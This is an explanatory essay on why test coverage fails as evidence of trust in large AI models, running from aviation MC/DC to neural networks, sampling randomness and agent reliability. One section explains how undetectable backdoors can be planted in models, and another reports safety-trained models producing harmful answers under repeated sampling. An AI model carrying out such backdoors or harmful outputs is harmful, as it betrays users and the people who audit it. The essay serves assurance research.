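# Why test coverage cannot show that a large AI model is trustworthy, and what might replace it

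## What test coverage is and why engineers trust it

Test coverage measures how much of a computer program's code has been run by tests. The first published account dates from 1963, and engineers now routinely treat coverage as one reason to trust software, including the software that flies aircraft. The measure suits large AI models badly because nearly every input runs the same code, the model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and the same question can get different answers at different times. Engineers can therefore learn very little from 100 per cent coverage about how the model will behave. Researchers have proposed substitutes, including counts of the artificial neurons that a test activates, statistical estimates of failure, mathematical proofs, and written arguments that combine several kinds of evidence. Judging these substitutes requires understanding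 what coverage does for ordinary software.

A test suite is a set of inputs for a system, together with a way of judging each result, called the test oracle. The oracle may be an expected value, a rule (an account balance must equal deposits minus withdrawals), a person who reads the output, or another model. Code coverage is the share of a program's statements, branches or conditions that the suite exercises. The oracle matters as much as the inputs, because a suite that ran every line but checked nothing would reach 100 per cent coverage and find only crashes.

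### From single statements to MC/DC

For example, an aircraft's computer should warn the crew when the landing gear is up (condition A) and either the aircraft is below a set height (B) or the flaps are in the landing position (C). The program contains one decision, "A and (B or C)", and one statement that sounds the warning when the decision is true.

Statement coverage counts the statements that tests have run. A single test with the gear up and the aircraft low achieves full statement coverage, but it would pass even if the program sounded the warning throughout every flight. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001), a guide for aviation engineers and certifiers, describes statement coverage as a minimal requirement at best. Branch coverage, which aviation engineers usually measure as decision coverage, requires every decision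 to come out both true and false. Adding a second test with the gear down achieves this here. But if the flaps are not in the landing position in either test, both tests would pass even if the programmer had forgotten condition C.

Path coverage requires a test for every route through the program. Ten independent two-way decisions in a row create 2^10, or 1,024, routes, and a loop with no fixed limit makes the number infinite. Most real programs have too many routes to test them all.

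Modified condition/decision coverage, or MC/DC, is a compromise. Every decision must come out both ways, every condition inside it must take both values, and tests must show that each condition independently affects the decision. The usual way to show independence is a pair of tests in which one condition changes, all the others stay fixed, and the decision changes too. Four tests are enough for the landing-gear warning:

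| Test | A: gear up | B: aircraft low | C: flaps set for landing | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the warning changes, so they show that A can change the warning on its own. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C. Three tests would not be enough, because they form only three pairs. If one pair differs only in A and another only in B, the third differs in both A and B, which leaves no pair to test C alone.

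In general, MC/DC requires at least n + 1 tests for a decision with n conditions, while testing every combination requires 2^n. Hayhurst and colleagues report that, of roughly 20,000 logical expressions in five avionics units from 1995, two had 36 conditions or more. At a hundred tests a second, testing every combination of 36 conditions would take nearly 22 years, whereas MC/DC can require as few as 37 tests.

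Using fewer tests can let faults through, and two suites of the same size that both fully meet MC/DC can differ in the faults they find. In the same example, if the programmer misplaces the brackets and writes "(A and B) or C", the aircraft will sound a gear warning whenever the flaps are set for landing, even with the gear safely down. All four tests in the table still pass. If test 2 is replaced with one in which the gear is down, the aircraft is high and the flaps are set for landing, the suite still meets MC/DC with four tests, because the new test pairs with test 4 to show that A independently affects the result, but it also catches the mistake.

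### What aviation uses MC/DC for

Airborne software usually gains approval through DO-178C, a guidance document that replaced DO-178B. It sorts software into levels by the harm a failure could do. Level A is for software whose failure could prevent continued safe flight and landing. Developers must achieve MC/DC for level A software. Under DO-178B, as Hayhurst and colleagues explain, levels A to C required statement coverage, levels A and B also required decision coverage, and only level A required MC/DC. NASA also requires MC/DC for its safety-critical software components.

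The coverage figure is meaningful because of the order in which engineers work. They write the requirements first, then derive the tests and their expected results from those requirements, and only then check which parts of the code the tests have exercised. According to *Tool-Supported Structural Coverage Analysis for DO-178C Compliant Software* (2015), the purpose of this check is to show that the requirements-based tests are adequate or to supply the data for improving them.

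Hayhurst and colleagues give an example where this matters. A requirement to detect a red stop light could become code that reads the red lamp directly, or code that reports red whenever neither the green nor the yellow lamp is on. A tester working from the requirement might try only a red light and a green light. Those tests are enough for the first version, but coverage analysis of the second shows that the yellow lamp never affected a result.

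A gap of this kind may mean that a test is missing, that a requirement is missing, or that the program contains code that no requirement explains. Certifiers worry most about unexplained code, because it may do something nobody intended. Engineers are not supposed to close the gap by reading the code and writing a test to fit it. Those who do tend to assume that the code's existing behavior is correct, and they cannot discover a requirement that the programmer never implemented.

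Rushby (2011) argues in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* that MC/DC also encourages engineers to write detailed requirements, because tests derived from the requirements can only reach every branch of the code if the requirements are about as detailed as the code. MC/DC also exposes unreachable code. Rushby warns that an alternative that achieved only thorough testing might lose both of these other benefits. It seems fair to check substitutes for coverage in any field for similar losses.

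### From coverage to trust

Engineers reason from coverage to trust roughly as follows. The tests ran every part of the program, and they passed. In service, the program can only run those same parts, so it will probably behave as it did under test. This reasoning depends on three assumptions.

The program's structure must divide its behaviour into parts. The program treats inputs that take the same branch the same way, so a test of one is evidence about the rest. This is only approximately true even of simple code. Hayhurst and colleagues describe a function that should switch on above an altitude of 2,500. Tests at 25 and at 32,000 satisfy MC/DC, but both would still pass if the programmer had typed 10,000 by mistake. Good testers therefore take the boundary from the requirement and add cases at it and on either side.

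The parts must also be finite. A program has a finite number of statements and decisions, and a tool can list them. Path coverage does not meet this requirement, which is one reason engineers settle for criteria whose parts they can count.

The remaining assumption is that a part needs to pass a test only once, because conventional code produces the same output whenever it has the same input and starting state. Programs that run several processes at once are sometimes an exception, because their output can depend on which process finishes first, but engineers treat this as a defect to remove.

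This reasoning doesn't produce a probability. Rushby points out that aviation regulators want a catastrophic failure condition to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours, while DO-178B required evidence that the software was correct, and more of it at higher levels. He judged that little attention had been paid to why more evidence of correctness should mean a lower failure rate. He thought the approach worked, but gave part of the credit to the industry's safety culture, long experience and slow pace of change, so trust has never had to rest on coverage alone.

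Test coverage does help engineers in four ways. First, it gives them a denominator, the total number of things to test, without which they cannot tell how much 5,000 tests covered. The total depends on the level of code at which they count. Hayhurst and colleagues cite an estimate that tests which run every statement of the source code may run 75 per cent or less of the machine-level statements the compiler generates from it.

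Engineers also use coverage to decide when to stop testing, which could otherwise go on indefinitely. A rule for when a test suite is good enough is called an adequacy criterion. In aviation, the criterion is set in advance. Elsewhere, developers tend to stop when coverage is high or when more tests add little to it, according to *ICSE 2014*, an Oregon State University notice about a study of open-source projects.

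A coverage tool also gives the file and line of any untested code, so a programmer can go and look at it.

Finally, an outsider can check a coverage figure. A regulator who doubts a claim of full MC/DC can take the tests and the code and work through the independence pairs. Hayhurst and colleagues wrote their tutorial partly so that certifiers could do this by hand, without the developer's tools.

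### How well coverage predicts the faults a suite will find

These services would be less useful if coverage had little to do with finding faults, and the evidence on that is mixed. In the best-known study, *Coverage Is Not Strongly Correlated with Test Suite Effectiveness*, Inozemtseva and Holmes (2014) took five open-source Java systems, the largest with 724,000 lines of code. They made 31,000 test suites by drawing random subsets of the developers' tests, with 1,000 subsets of 3 tests, 1,000 of 10, 1,000 of 30 and so on. For each suite they measured coverage and counted how many mutants it detected. A mutant is a copy of the program with one small artificial fault.

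They compared the two rankings with Kendall's tau, a correlation that equals 1 when the suites with more coverage are always the more effective ones and 0 when the two orders are unrelated. With suites of all sizes together, the figures for statement coverage were these:

| System | Share of all mutants detected | Share of mutants detected in the code that ran |
|---|---|---|
| Apache POI | 0.94 | 0.75 |
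| Closure | 0.95 | 0.83 |
| HSQLDB | 0.81 | −0.35 |
| JFreeChart | 0.91 | 0.50 |
| Joda Time | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The correlations in the first column are high partly because bigger suites both have more coverage and find more faults. When Inozemtseva and Holmes repeated the comparison among suites with equal numbers of tests, the correlation always fell. For Joda Time it dropped from at least 0.80 to practically nothing. For Apache POI, measured by the share of all mutants detected, it fell from 0.94 to between 0.46 and 0.85, depending on suite size and type of coverage. Stricter kinds of coverage predicted fault detection no better than statement coverage. Inozemtseva and Holmes advised against using a coverage percentage as a quality target, but said that low coverage may still mean a suite is inadequate. The coverage report still identifies code that needs tests, since no test can find a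 fault in code it never runs.

Comparing suites of equal size may not be the right comparison. In *Code Coverage for Suite Evaluation by Developers* (2014), published at the same conference, Gopinath and colleagues observed that practitioners rarely choose between suites for one program. They usually have one suite and want to know whether it is any good. Across a large set of open-source projects, coverage predicted the share of mutants detected, and statement coverage predicted it best. Inozemtseva and Holmes replied that the study's statistical model could not cleanly separate the effect of coverage from that of size. The two findings are compatible, because coverage can be informative when nothing else is known about a suite but add little once the number of tests is known.

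Inozemtseva and Holmes also suggested that aviation's MC/DC requirement may add expense without adding quality, but their data only weakly support this. They measured a different criterion, which counts every combination of conditions, and they used random selections of tests, whereas aviation derives its tests from requirements. Their suites also rarely reached very high coverage, where some earlier studies had found that the benefit first appears, and Level A software has to reach 100 per cent. The study does weaken the case for the stopping rule most developers use, which is to stop testing once coverage reaches a target such as 80 per cent.

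### Justified trust

A high coverage figure can inspire misplaced confidence, so trust needs a definition that does not depend on how anyone feels. Engineers use the term assurance, which the international standard ISO/IEC/IEEE *Systems and software engineering* (2025) defines as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved". The standard also defines a claim as a true-or-false statement about a definite property of the system. It sets limits on the property's value, the conditions and period in which the claim holds, and the remaining uncertainty.

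Trust in a system is justified when confidence in a stated claim about it is no greater than the evidence and argument support. The claim must be more specific than "This model is trustworthy." An example is "On questions of the kind our customers send, this model gives a wrong dosage in fewer than one answer in 10,000," because people can argue about what evidence would establish it.

Users may trust a system more or less than the evidence justifies. Someone who has had a hundred good answers about cooking from a chatbot may trust it with a tax return, while another person may distrust a well-tested autopilot because flying frightens them. IDA, a research institute that advises the US Department of Defense, therefore distinguishes three questions in the assurance of AI systems: whose trust is needed (for IDA, the authority that permits the system's use), how much confidence that authority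 requires given the risks and benefits, and how much confidence the available evidence justifies. The authority should permit use only when the evidence justifies the confidence the authority requires.

Evidence about the system alone may not be enough. *Assurance and Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2017) bases confidence on justified beliefs about both the system and its environment, which is why the dosage claim specified whose questions it was about. AI adds a harder problem. According to *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024), classical assurance requires a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, and engineers generally regard that as infeasible for machine learning.

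### How a language model produces text

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models. A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and computes how probable each possible next piece of text, called a token, is. A token may be a whole word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space, and a typical model has a fixed list of tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

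The computation is mostly multiplication and addition. The model turns the input tokens into lists of numbers and passes these through many layers, each of which combines them with stored numbers called parameters. Large models have billions of parameters, which are set by training rather than written by hand. Training starts with random values and adjusts them a little at a time, over an enormous amount of text, so that the model assigns a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Developers then train the model further on example conversations and on ratings of its answers, which turns a text predictor into an assistant. A programmer can usually explain what a line of conventional software is for, but a single parameter doesn't implement any requirement, and usually nobody can say what it is for.

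After the last layer the model has one score for every token on its list. A standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the tokens and T is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are only three candidates, "yes", "no" and "perhaps", with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1 their probabilities are about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. At 0.5 they are 87, 12 and 2 per cent (rounding takes the total past 100), and at 2 they are 51, 31 and 19. A low temperature concentrates the choice on the favourite and a high one spreads it out. At a temperature of zero, where the formula would divide by zero, the software by convention just takes the token with the highest score.

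At any other setting, the software draws a token at random according to these probabilities, a step called sampling. It adds the token to the end of the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the longer text. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the answer or reaches a length limit. Because each token becomes part of the input for the next, a single different draw early on can change the rest of the answer. Someone who asks the same question twice may get "yes" one time and "no" the next, with a page of different reasons each time.

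## Why running all of a model's parameters tests almost nothing

Engineers can reason from coverage to trust only if a program's branches sort its inputs into groups whose members it treats alike. A neural network has almost no such branches. It consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies the numbers it receives by its parameters, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. This function is often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves a positive sum unchanged and turns a negative one into zero. A forward pass takes an input through all the layers. Its code is a fixed sequence of matrix multiplications, each followed by the same simple function.

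The software libraries that carry out the multiplications do contain branches. But *TensorFuzz* (Odena and Goodfellow, 2018) explains that many of these depend on the size of the matrices, which the network's design fixes. Different inputs therefore often run the same lines and take the same branches, yet produce quite different outputs. A chatbot also samples its tokens in a loop that checks for the token that ends the answer, but this check has nothing to do with whether the answer is right.

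A network with two hidden neurons can show the problem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) uses one whose output always equals its input. For an input x, one neuron can compute ReLU(x) and the other ReLU(−x), and the output is the first minus the second, which is x. Suppose training had set the last parameter to +1 instead of −1. The network would then add the two activations and return the absolute value of x. A test with x = 3 runs every line of code, uses every parameter and gets the right answer from both versions. Only a negative input exposes the fault. If a programmer had written a separate branch for negative numbers, the coverage report would have shown that no test had run it.

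Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) measured the effect on fifteen real networks in *DeepXplore*, three for each of five tasks. They ran ten randomly chosen test inputs through each network and recorded the share of Python lines that ran. They also recorded neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeded 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1, for at least one input.

| Task | Code coverage | Neuron coverage (range over three networks) |
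|---|---|---|
| Recognising handwritten digits | 100% | 25.7–33.1% |
| Classifying photographs | 100% | 0.3–1.5% |
| Steering a car | 100% | 2.5–3.9% |
| Detecting malicious PDF files | 100% | 17.3–19.8% |
| Detecting malicious Android apps | 100% | 10–28.6% |

For most of the networks, a single input gave 100 per cent code coverage. Counting Python lines is a crude measure, since most of the computation happens in compiled libraries, but Odena and Goodfellow's point about matrix sizes suggests that a finer count would not help much. The networks were tiny by current standards, with 132,057 neurons in total, but the code coverage result should hold for larger ones because a bigger matrix does not need more lines of code. The low neuron coverage figures depend on the threshold, and they show only that neuron coverage is harder to maximise than code coverage, not that it is a good measure.

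### Whether mixture-of-experts models bring branches back

A dense language model uses essentially all its parameters on every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts, in which some layers contain many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts. A small component called the router scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) reports that such models can use as little as 2 to 15 per cent of their parameters on a given input. The router's choice is a real branch that depends on the input, so a tester could count the experts that a test suite has reached.

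The count would be informative if each expert handled one kind of input, such as medical text, because testing that expert would then give evidence about other medical questions. Lasy and colleagues checked this in two models. They broke the models' internal activations down into recognisable features. For each expert, they picked the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it, and grouped these by meaning. If an expert had a single speciality, all 20 should fall into one group. The average was 11.3 groups in gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, and 10.8 in a smaller model. Assigning features to groups at random would have given about 16.6, so the experts have some coherence, but each still handles many unrelated subjects.

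In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked whether different subjects use different experts. They sorted exam questions into nine fields, from mathematics to law, and listed the experts each field used most. For each pair of fields, they divided the number of experts on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was about 0.87 in all three models they studied. For comparison, two lists of eight experts score 0.78 if they share seven and 1 if they share all eight. Some of this overlap may come from the format, since all the questions were multiple choice and the main analysis looked at routing only for the last token.

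Routers can produce more specialized experts. *Grassmannian Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) describes a 1.3-billion-parameter model with a purpose-built router, in which one expert handles 78 per cent of the tokens in computer code and 65 per cent of the mathematical tokens. Most of the other experts remain generalists.

Even a perfectly specialized expert would run the same matrix multiplications on every input it received, so running all of its parameters would still test almost nothing. Testing every combination of experts is infeasible because there are too many. One of the models that Wang and colleagues studied picks 8 experts out of 128 in each layer, which allows about 1.4 trillion selections per layer for every token. Path coverage of ordinary programs also fails because there are too many possible paths.

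### Counting patterns and prompts

A tester might count the states of the network rather than lines of code. A ReLU neuron is either on, with a positive activation, or off, at zero, so a network of n such neurons has up to 2^n combinations of on and off, called activation patterns. A pattern is a little like a path through a program, because the network computes a single linear function for all the inputs that share it. Katz and colleagues worked with prototype collision-avoidance networks for unmanned aircraft, each with 300 ReLU neurons and therefore up to 2^300, or about 2 × 10^90, patterns. Running a billion tests a second for a billion years would complete about 3 × 10^25 tests.

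Most of those patterns can never occur. Hanin and Rolnick (2019) give the reason in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*. If a network has two inputs, each neuron in the first layer switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of possible inputs. Three hundred lines cut a plane into at most 45,151 regions, and each region has one pattern, so a single layer of 300 neurons has at most 45,151 patterns. In deeper layers the lines bend, which could in principle create vastly more regions. Hanin and Rolnick proved that, under some conditions on the parameters, the average number stays small. A network with N neurons and d inputs, where N is much larger than d, typically has about

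N^d / d!

patterns. Their small trained networks stayed close to this estimate too. For 300 neurons and five inputs it comes to about 20 billion, which is a lot of tests but nothing like 10^90.

This helps little with large models, because the estimate grows very quickly with the number of inputs. For 10,000 neurons and 1,000 inputs, it is more than 10^1,400. Most current language models also use smoother functions than ReLU, so a neuron fades out instead of switching off, and there is no exact boundary to count. Odena and Goodfellow considered treating every new set of activations as new coverage, but rejected the idea because almost any input would qualify. A coverage percentage is therefore of little use for either code or activations, since one test can run all the code and no test suite could produce every set of activations.

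A model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens can receive 50,000^100, or about 10^470, different prompts of exactly 100 tokens. Nearly all of them are gibberish, but even if a writer had only ten sensible choices for each token, there would still be 10^100 prompts, and people often send chatbots documents thousands of tokens long.

### Parameters have no requirements

Aviation engineers can try to trace an untested line of code to a requirement, but no parameter has one, because training set its value. By a certifier's standards, the entire network is therefore unexplained code. Pei and colleagues observe that a network's rules are mostly unknown even to its developers. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023), in *Input Distribution Coverage*, add that networks also lack an input specification. Testers could take the altitude function's boundary from its requirement, but no document defines where a photograph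 stops being a picture of a cat.

Tracing parameters to requirements would be hard even if somebody wrote the requirements down afterwards, because a parameter usually serves several behaviours. Lasy and colleagues describe the likely cause, superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons without much harm.

For example, the activations of two neurons form a plane, which has room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can fit in three features by setting their directions 120 degrees apart. When feature A is present alone at strength 1, the network reads 1 for A and −0.5 for each of B and C, and a ReLU turns the negative readings into zero. Testing each feature alone therefore uses all the parameters and finds nothing wrong. But when A and B occur together, each interferes with the other, and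 the network reads both at half strength. An engineer who adjusted a parameter to fix the reading of A could easily disturb B or C.

### Why a sample might be enough

Nobody tests all the inputs of ordinary software either. A function that adds two 64-bit integers has 2^128 possible inputs, about 3 × 10^38, and engineers trust it after running a few tests and looking at the code. So the number of possible inputs can't by itself be the reason testing falls short for neural networks.

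Networks may even be easier to test by sampling than programs are. Pei and colleagues describe a program with a bug that appears only when the input is one particular 32-bit number. A random test has about one chance in four billion of finding it. By contrast, a network with ReLU neurons computes a continuous function, so a very small change to the input cannot make its scores jump. Developers also train networks to give correct answers on inputs outside the training data. If a network does this well, each correct answer is evidence about many similar inputs. Hanin and Rolnick's result gives this view some support, since they found trained networks to be much simpler than their size allows.

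The argument holds for typical inputs, and developers rely on it whenever they measure accuracy on data they kept out of training. It is weaker for text, where similar inputs may need opposite answers, such as a question with and without the word "not". It also depends on how quickly the function changes, and a continuous function of many inputs can change very quickly.

Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly so that a network gets them wrong. Sun, Huang and colleagues, in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, treat them as the network's equivalent of bugs. Even a simple model can have them. Suppose a score is the sum of 10,000 inputs, each multiplied by 0.01 or −0.01. Changing every input by 0.01, always in the direction that raises the score, adds 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 1, which could easily reverse a decision. If the directions are random, the changes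 mostly cancel out and the score typically moves by about 0.01. Testing with small random changes will therefore make the system look stable, even though an attacker who can calculate the right direction will break it at the first attempt.

Some of the slight changes that cause errors can occur without an attacker. In one of Pei and colleagues' examples, a network for steering a car correctly turned left on a photograph of a bend, but turned right, into the guardrail, on a slightly darker version of the same photograph. Dusk could cause the same error. A sample of daytime photographs is good evidence about daytime driving, but a tester who wants to know how the network drives at dusk has to include photographs taken at dusk.

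### Triggers that no efficient test can find

A backdoor is a behaviour that someone plants in a model and can switch on with a secret trigger. An attacker might train a language model to produce a harmful answer whenever the prompt contains five particular tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 3 × 10^23 such sequences, so random prompts won't find the right one. In ordinary code, a planted special case usually appears in the coverage report as a line that no test has run. A network processes the trigger with the same code and parameters as any other input, so a coverage report wouldn't reveal it.

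Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors can escape every efficient test, meaning any test whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. They imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The bank checks the model's accuracy on its own data and finds it acceptable. But the company has kept a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering it very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the loan amount.

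Their first construction works for any model and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a signature checker to the model. The checker reads part of each application as a message and the rest as a possible signature on that message. If the signature is valid, the checker overrides the model's answer, and otherwise it does nothing. To find an application on which the altered model and the original differ, the bank would have to forge a signature. Like nearly all of modern cryptography, the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The proof covers a bank that can only submit applications and read the answers. A bank that can inspect the network might notice the checker, but it still could not work out an application that triggers it.

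Goldwasser and colleagues' other constructions hide the backdoor even from someone who has all the parameters and the training data. They apply to much simpler networks, with one hidden layer whose parameters the trainer draws at random and never adjusts. The company follows the prescribed training procedure exactly but replaces the random numbers with others that contain a hidden pattern. For one type of network, distinguishing the replacements from the original random numbers would require solving problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe to be intractable. The version for ReLU networks relies on a less standard assumption, that it is hard to find a small, fully connected group hidden in a large random network of links.

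These assumptions are reasonable, but the result is a long way from current language models. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept, since developers normally go on to adjust all the layers of a network and nobody has shown that the hidden pattern would survive this. In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out that the lattice version has a further weakness, because someone without the key can efficiently find alterations that work even better than the company's. Their own construction extends to deep networks and withstands tests with unlimited computing power, but it needs a first layer of random numbers that training does not change. It also gives the attacker a different ability, that of finding very different inputs that the network treats as almost identical.

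*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) shows that an attacker who plants a trigger only through the labels on training examples can't give it this kind of protection. If the model could learn the trigger from those examples during training, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn it the same way. This is little help to a tester who has never seen the trigger and has no examples, but it does mean that the strongest backdoors require control over the training run itself.

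The theorem limits what a tester can claim. If an efficient test could certify that a network of one of these types has no backdoor, it would also distinguish honest networks from tampered ones, which the proof rules out. Evidence about how the developer made the model can help where tests of the finished model cannot. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the client could supply the random numbers and demand proof that the trainer used them. The theorem doesn't establish how often an untampered model will fail, and it gives no reason to think that honest training creates secret triggers.

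A large model has too many parameters and possible inputs for anyone to test everything, but testers can still learn from a sample. The margin of error in an opinion poll depends on how many people answer, and hardly at all on whether the country has five million voters or three hundred million. Likewise, an estimate from 10,000 randomly chosen prompts is no less accurate because 10^470 are possible, provided that the tester draws them from the kind of prompts the model will receive and judges the answers correctly. The same holds for the bank's tampered model. Its backdoor can stay hidden only if ordinary applications almost never trigger it, so the accuracy the bank measured is about right for ordinary applicants but useless for predicting how the model will treat those who have paid the company for its key.

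## Why one passed test settles little when outputs are random

A conventional program that passes a test will pass it again, so engineers usually run each test once. A language model draws its answer from a probability distribution, so it has only some probability of passing on each run. A model that gives an acceptable answer only 5 per cent of the time will still pass one run in twenty, so at the usual 95 per cent confidence, a single pass rules out only pass probabilities below 5 per cent. A single failure can be more conclusive when the requirement is that the model must never do something, because one correctly judged violation shows that the model does not meet it.

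Even a modest chance of failure becomes serious when a task is repeated. A model that completes a task with probability 0.9 completes it eight times in a row with probability 0.9^8, or about 0.43. Someone who gives it the task once a day is more likely than not to see a failure within eight days.

### Where the variation comes from

Developers introduce some of the variation on purpose by sampling at a temperature above zero. At temperature zero the answer should never change, but on most services it does because of rounding.

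Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He and Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) traces why a model can compute different numbers for the same request to the way servers group requests, not to the unpredictable order in which a chip's cores finish their work, which was a common explanation. A server processes requests from several users together in a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for different batch sizes. Repeating exactly the same batch gives exactly the same numbers, but users can't control how many other people are using the server.

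In one experiment, a Qwen model with 235 billion parameters received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and produced 80 distinct answers, the most common of which appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged on Feynman's birthplace, with 992 giving "Queens, New York" and 8 giving "New York City". When the model used arithmetic routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical. These routines are slower. In a separate trial on a smaller model, a batch of requests took 42 seconds with them instead of 26.

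Rounding matters most when no next token is nearly certain. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that rounding significantly shifts token probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8 but hardly affects those near 0 or 1. A long answer contains many tokens with probabilities in the middle range, and rounding needs to change only one of them for two answers to diverge.

Agents, which are language models that use software tools in a loop, add variation because a tool may time out or return something different from last time. Agents also magnify small differences, as Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) show in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*. They ran a coding agent twice at temperature zero on the same request to change Django, a web framework. The two runs matched for 93 tokens, then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first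 run searched a single file and inserted the new code in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and completed the task.

The model may also change between tests. Many companies use a model through an API, an interface that lets their programs send it prompts, and the provider can change the model or the machines it runs on without telling its customers. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, for more than four months. Every hour, the researchers sent the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities of the most likely first tokens in the reply. They flagged 37 suspected changes at seven of the ten providers, and none at OpenAI.

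No provider confirmed any of these suspicions, and the method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware. But one provider, Nebius, told Chauvin and colleagues that it makes changes regularly. An earlier paper, *Model Equality Testing* (2024), found that 11 of 31 endpoints for Meta's Llama models gave a different distribution of answers than the parameters Meta had released.

### Ten thousand answers to the same question

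Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, measured how much harmful behavior a test can miss when it samples only one answer. They gave five small, safety-trained open models 313 harmful requests, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details. They did not use jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety training. Each model answered each request once at temperature 0 and 10,000 times at temperature 1. A classifier scored every answer on a five-point scale from 0 to 1, and a score of 0.75 or more counted as harmful.

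| Model | Requests with a harmful answer, one output at temperature zero | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The last column doesn't mean that Llama-3.1-8B usually complies. Each request has an elicitation probability q, the chance that one sampled answer is harmful. The chance of at least one harmful answer in n samples is

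1 − (1 − q)^n

If q is 1 in 10,000, a single sample will almost certainly miss the behaviour, but there is a 63 per cent chance that it will appear at least once in 10,000 samples. A request can therefore count towards the last column even if the model refuses it nearly every time. Even such rare compliance matters for a service that answers millions of requests a day. The same paper develops a way to estimate these small probabilities from far fewer samples.

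The number of samples also affected which model looked safer. Llama-3.1-8B at first gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but after 1,000 samples per request the order had reversed. This can happen when one model has a few requests with a high q and another has many with a low q. Suppose model A gives a harmful answer 10 per cent of the time to ten of the 313 requests and never to the others, while model B does so 0.1 per cent of the time to all of them. If people make each request once, B is safer, because it will produce about 0.3 harmful answers on average and A will produce one. If attackers make each request 10,000 times, A is safer, because it will fail on ten requests and B on practically all 313.

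Errors by the classifier matter more here than in most experiments. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those errors alone would put 63 per cent of requests in the last column. The classifier was probably much more accurate than that on Olmo's answers, because an error rate of 1 in 50,000 would account for Olmo's entire 17.9 per cent, but it may have been less accurate on the other models' answers. The models were also far smaller than the leading ones, did not reason before answering, and faced single questions rather than conversations. The percentages may not carry over to larger models, but testing one answer per request can miss failures in any model that samples its answers.

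### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Developers of agents usually report pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt. Two other measures describe what happens over k attempts. Pass@k is the chance that at least one succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all of them do. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k

For p = 0.9 and k = 8, the first is 99.999999 per cent and the second 43 per cent.

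Testers don't know p, the chance that a single run succeeds, so they run the task m times and count the successes, c. They then estimate pass^k, the chance that k runs all succeed, as the share of possible selections of k runs that contain only successes. This share is C(c, k) / C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. If an agent succeeds in 9 runs out of 10, 126 of the 252 possible selections of five runs avoid the failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is 50 per cent. The estimate of pass@5, the chance that at least one of five runs succeeds, is 100 per cent, because every selection includes a success.

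Bjarnason and colleagues estimated these measures for six combinations of a model and the software that connects it to its tools. They ran each combination ten times at each of two temperatures on 500 programming tasks, for a total of 60,000 runs. One combination, built on the open model DeepSWE-preview, solved 34.4 per cent of tasks on an average attempt. It solved 52.9 per cent at least once in five attempts, and 15.5 per cent in all five attempts.

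If the agent had the same 34.4 per cent chance of solving every task, it would have solved about 88 per cent of tasks at least once in five attempts and 0.5 per cent all five times. The measured figures are much closer together because the agent solves some tasks nearly always and others almost never. A user who wants to rely on it needs to know which tasks it solves consistently.

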